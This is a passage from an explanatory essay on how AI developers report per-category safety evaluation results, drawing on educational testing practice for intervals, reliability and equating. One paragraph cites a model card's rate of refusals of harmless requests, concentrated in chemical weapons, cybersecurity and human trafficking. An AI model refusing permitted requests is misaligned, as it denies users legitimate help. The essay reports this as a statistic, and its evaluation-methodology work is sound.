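- To decide which hazard to work on first, use neither score alone. Fraud and the category with 4 harmful responses are practically tied, so severity should settle the order.
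- To compare fraud with the previous version, use the raw results of both versions on the same prompts.

Arawjo advises showing intervals instead of standard errors, because a standard error implies a symmetrical, bell-shaped distribution and invites overconfidence.

Adjusted scores are harder to explain. Sinharay and colleagues suggest presenting them as predictions of how a test taker would do on another version of the test. The developer could write that about 14% of responses to a new set of similar fraud prompts would probably be harmful. Readers can understand that claim without knowing statistics, and the developer can test it by writing the new prompts.

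### How this compares with current practice

Developers' system cards contain parts of such a row. *Section 8*, an online summary of the appendix to the 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives an overall rate of harmless responses to violating requests of 97.84%, about 1.4 points lower than for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had also changed the tests since earlier cards by adding a category for illegal and controlled substances, separating suicide and self-harm from disordered eating, and merging two categories on child sexual abuse.

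Such changes may well improve the test, but they make trends harder to read. Unless both models answered the same prompts, some of the 1.4 points could come from the new category. A new or merged category also has no directly comparable earlier rate to use as a predictor in the adjustment. A developer can solve both problems by running the older model on the new categories and publishing its raw counts next to the new model's.

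Written comments can identify problem categories that an overall rate hides. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes a rate of 0.23% for refusing harmless requests, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1. According to the card, the refusals occurred mainly in chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Readers would need the counts for those areas to judge the size of the problem. In its comment on hate in the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI also says whether the change was statistically significant.

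A row should also name the exact configuration that the developer tested. Anthropic's September 2026 card covers both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have different safeguards, so a biology score for one could be badly wrong for the other.

Official guidance is moving toward reporting uncertainty. Arawjo cites proposed guidelines in which the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the US standards agency NIST ask evaluators to give confidence intervals and correct for errors by language-model graders. He notes that such guidelines often don't specify which methods to use, particularly for small samples.

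Educational testing has had stricter rules for decades. Sinharay and colleagues quote two from the 1999 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American professional associations. Standard 5.12 prohibits reporting scores for individuals unless their "validity, comparability, and reliability" have been established. Standard 1.12 requires evidence that the scores are distinct when a test gives more than one. Sinharay and colleagues apply both rules to subscores and don't consider them too demanding, because a wrong subscore can send someone to lessons they don't need.

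The developer's fraud score would be unlikely to meet either standard. Its reliability would be about .36 among models whose true rates vary by 5 points, and the developer can't run the added-value test to show that the score is distinct with only one model. An exam board should drop such a score, but a safety developer who did so would lose the only direct evidence that fraud may be over the limit. It would be better to publish the count and its interval, and leave out any ranking or profile of strengths and weaknesses that 20 prompts can't support.

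When categories change, comparability is the hardest requirement to meet. Exam boards use *equating*, which adjusts scores for differences in difficulty between versions of a test, so that a given score means the same each year. Sinharay and colleagues recommend equating subscores too, but warn that often only the total can be equated, because two versions share too few items in any one category. AI developers have an advantage because they can run an old model on the new prompts if they still have access to it.
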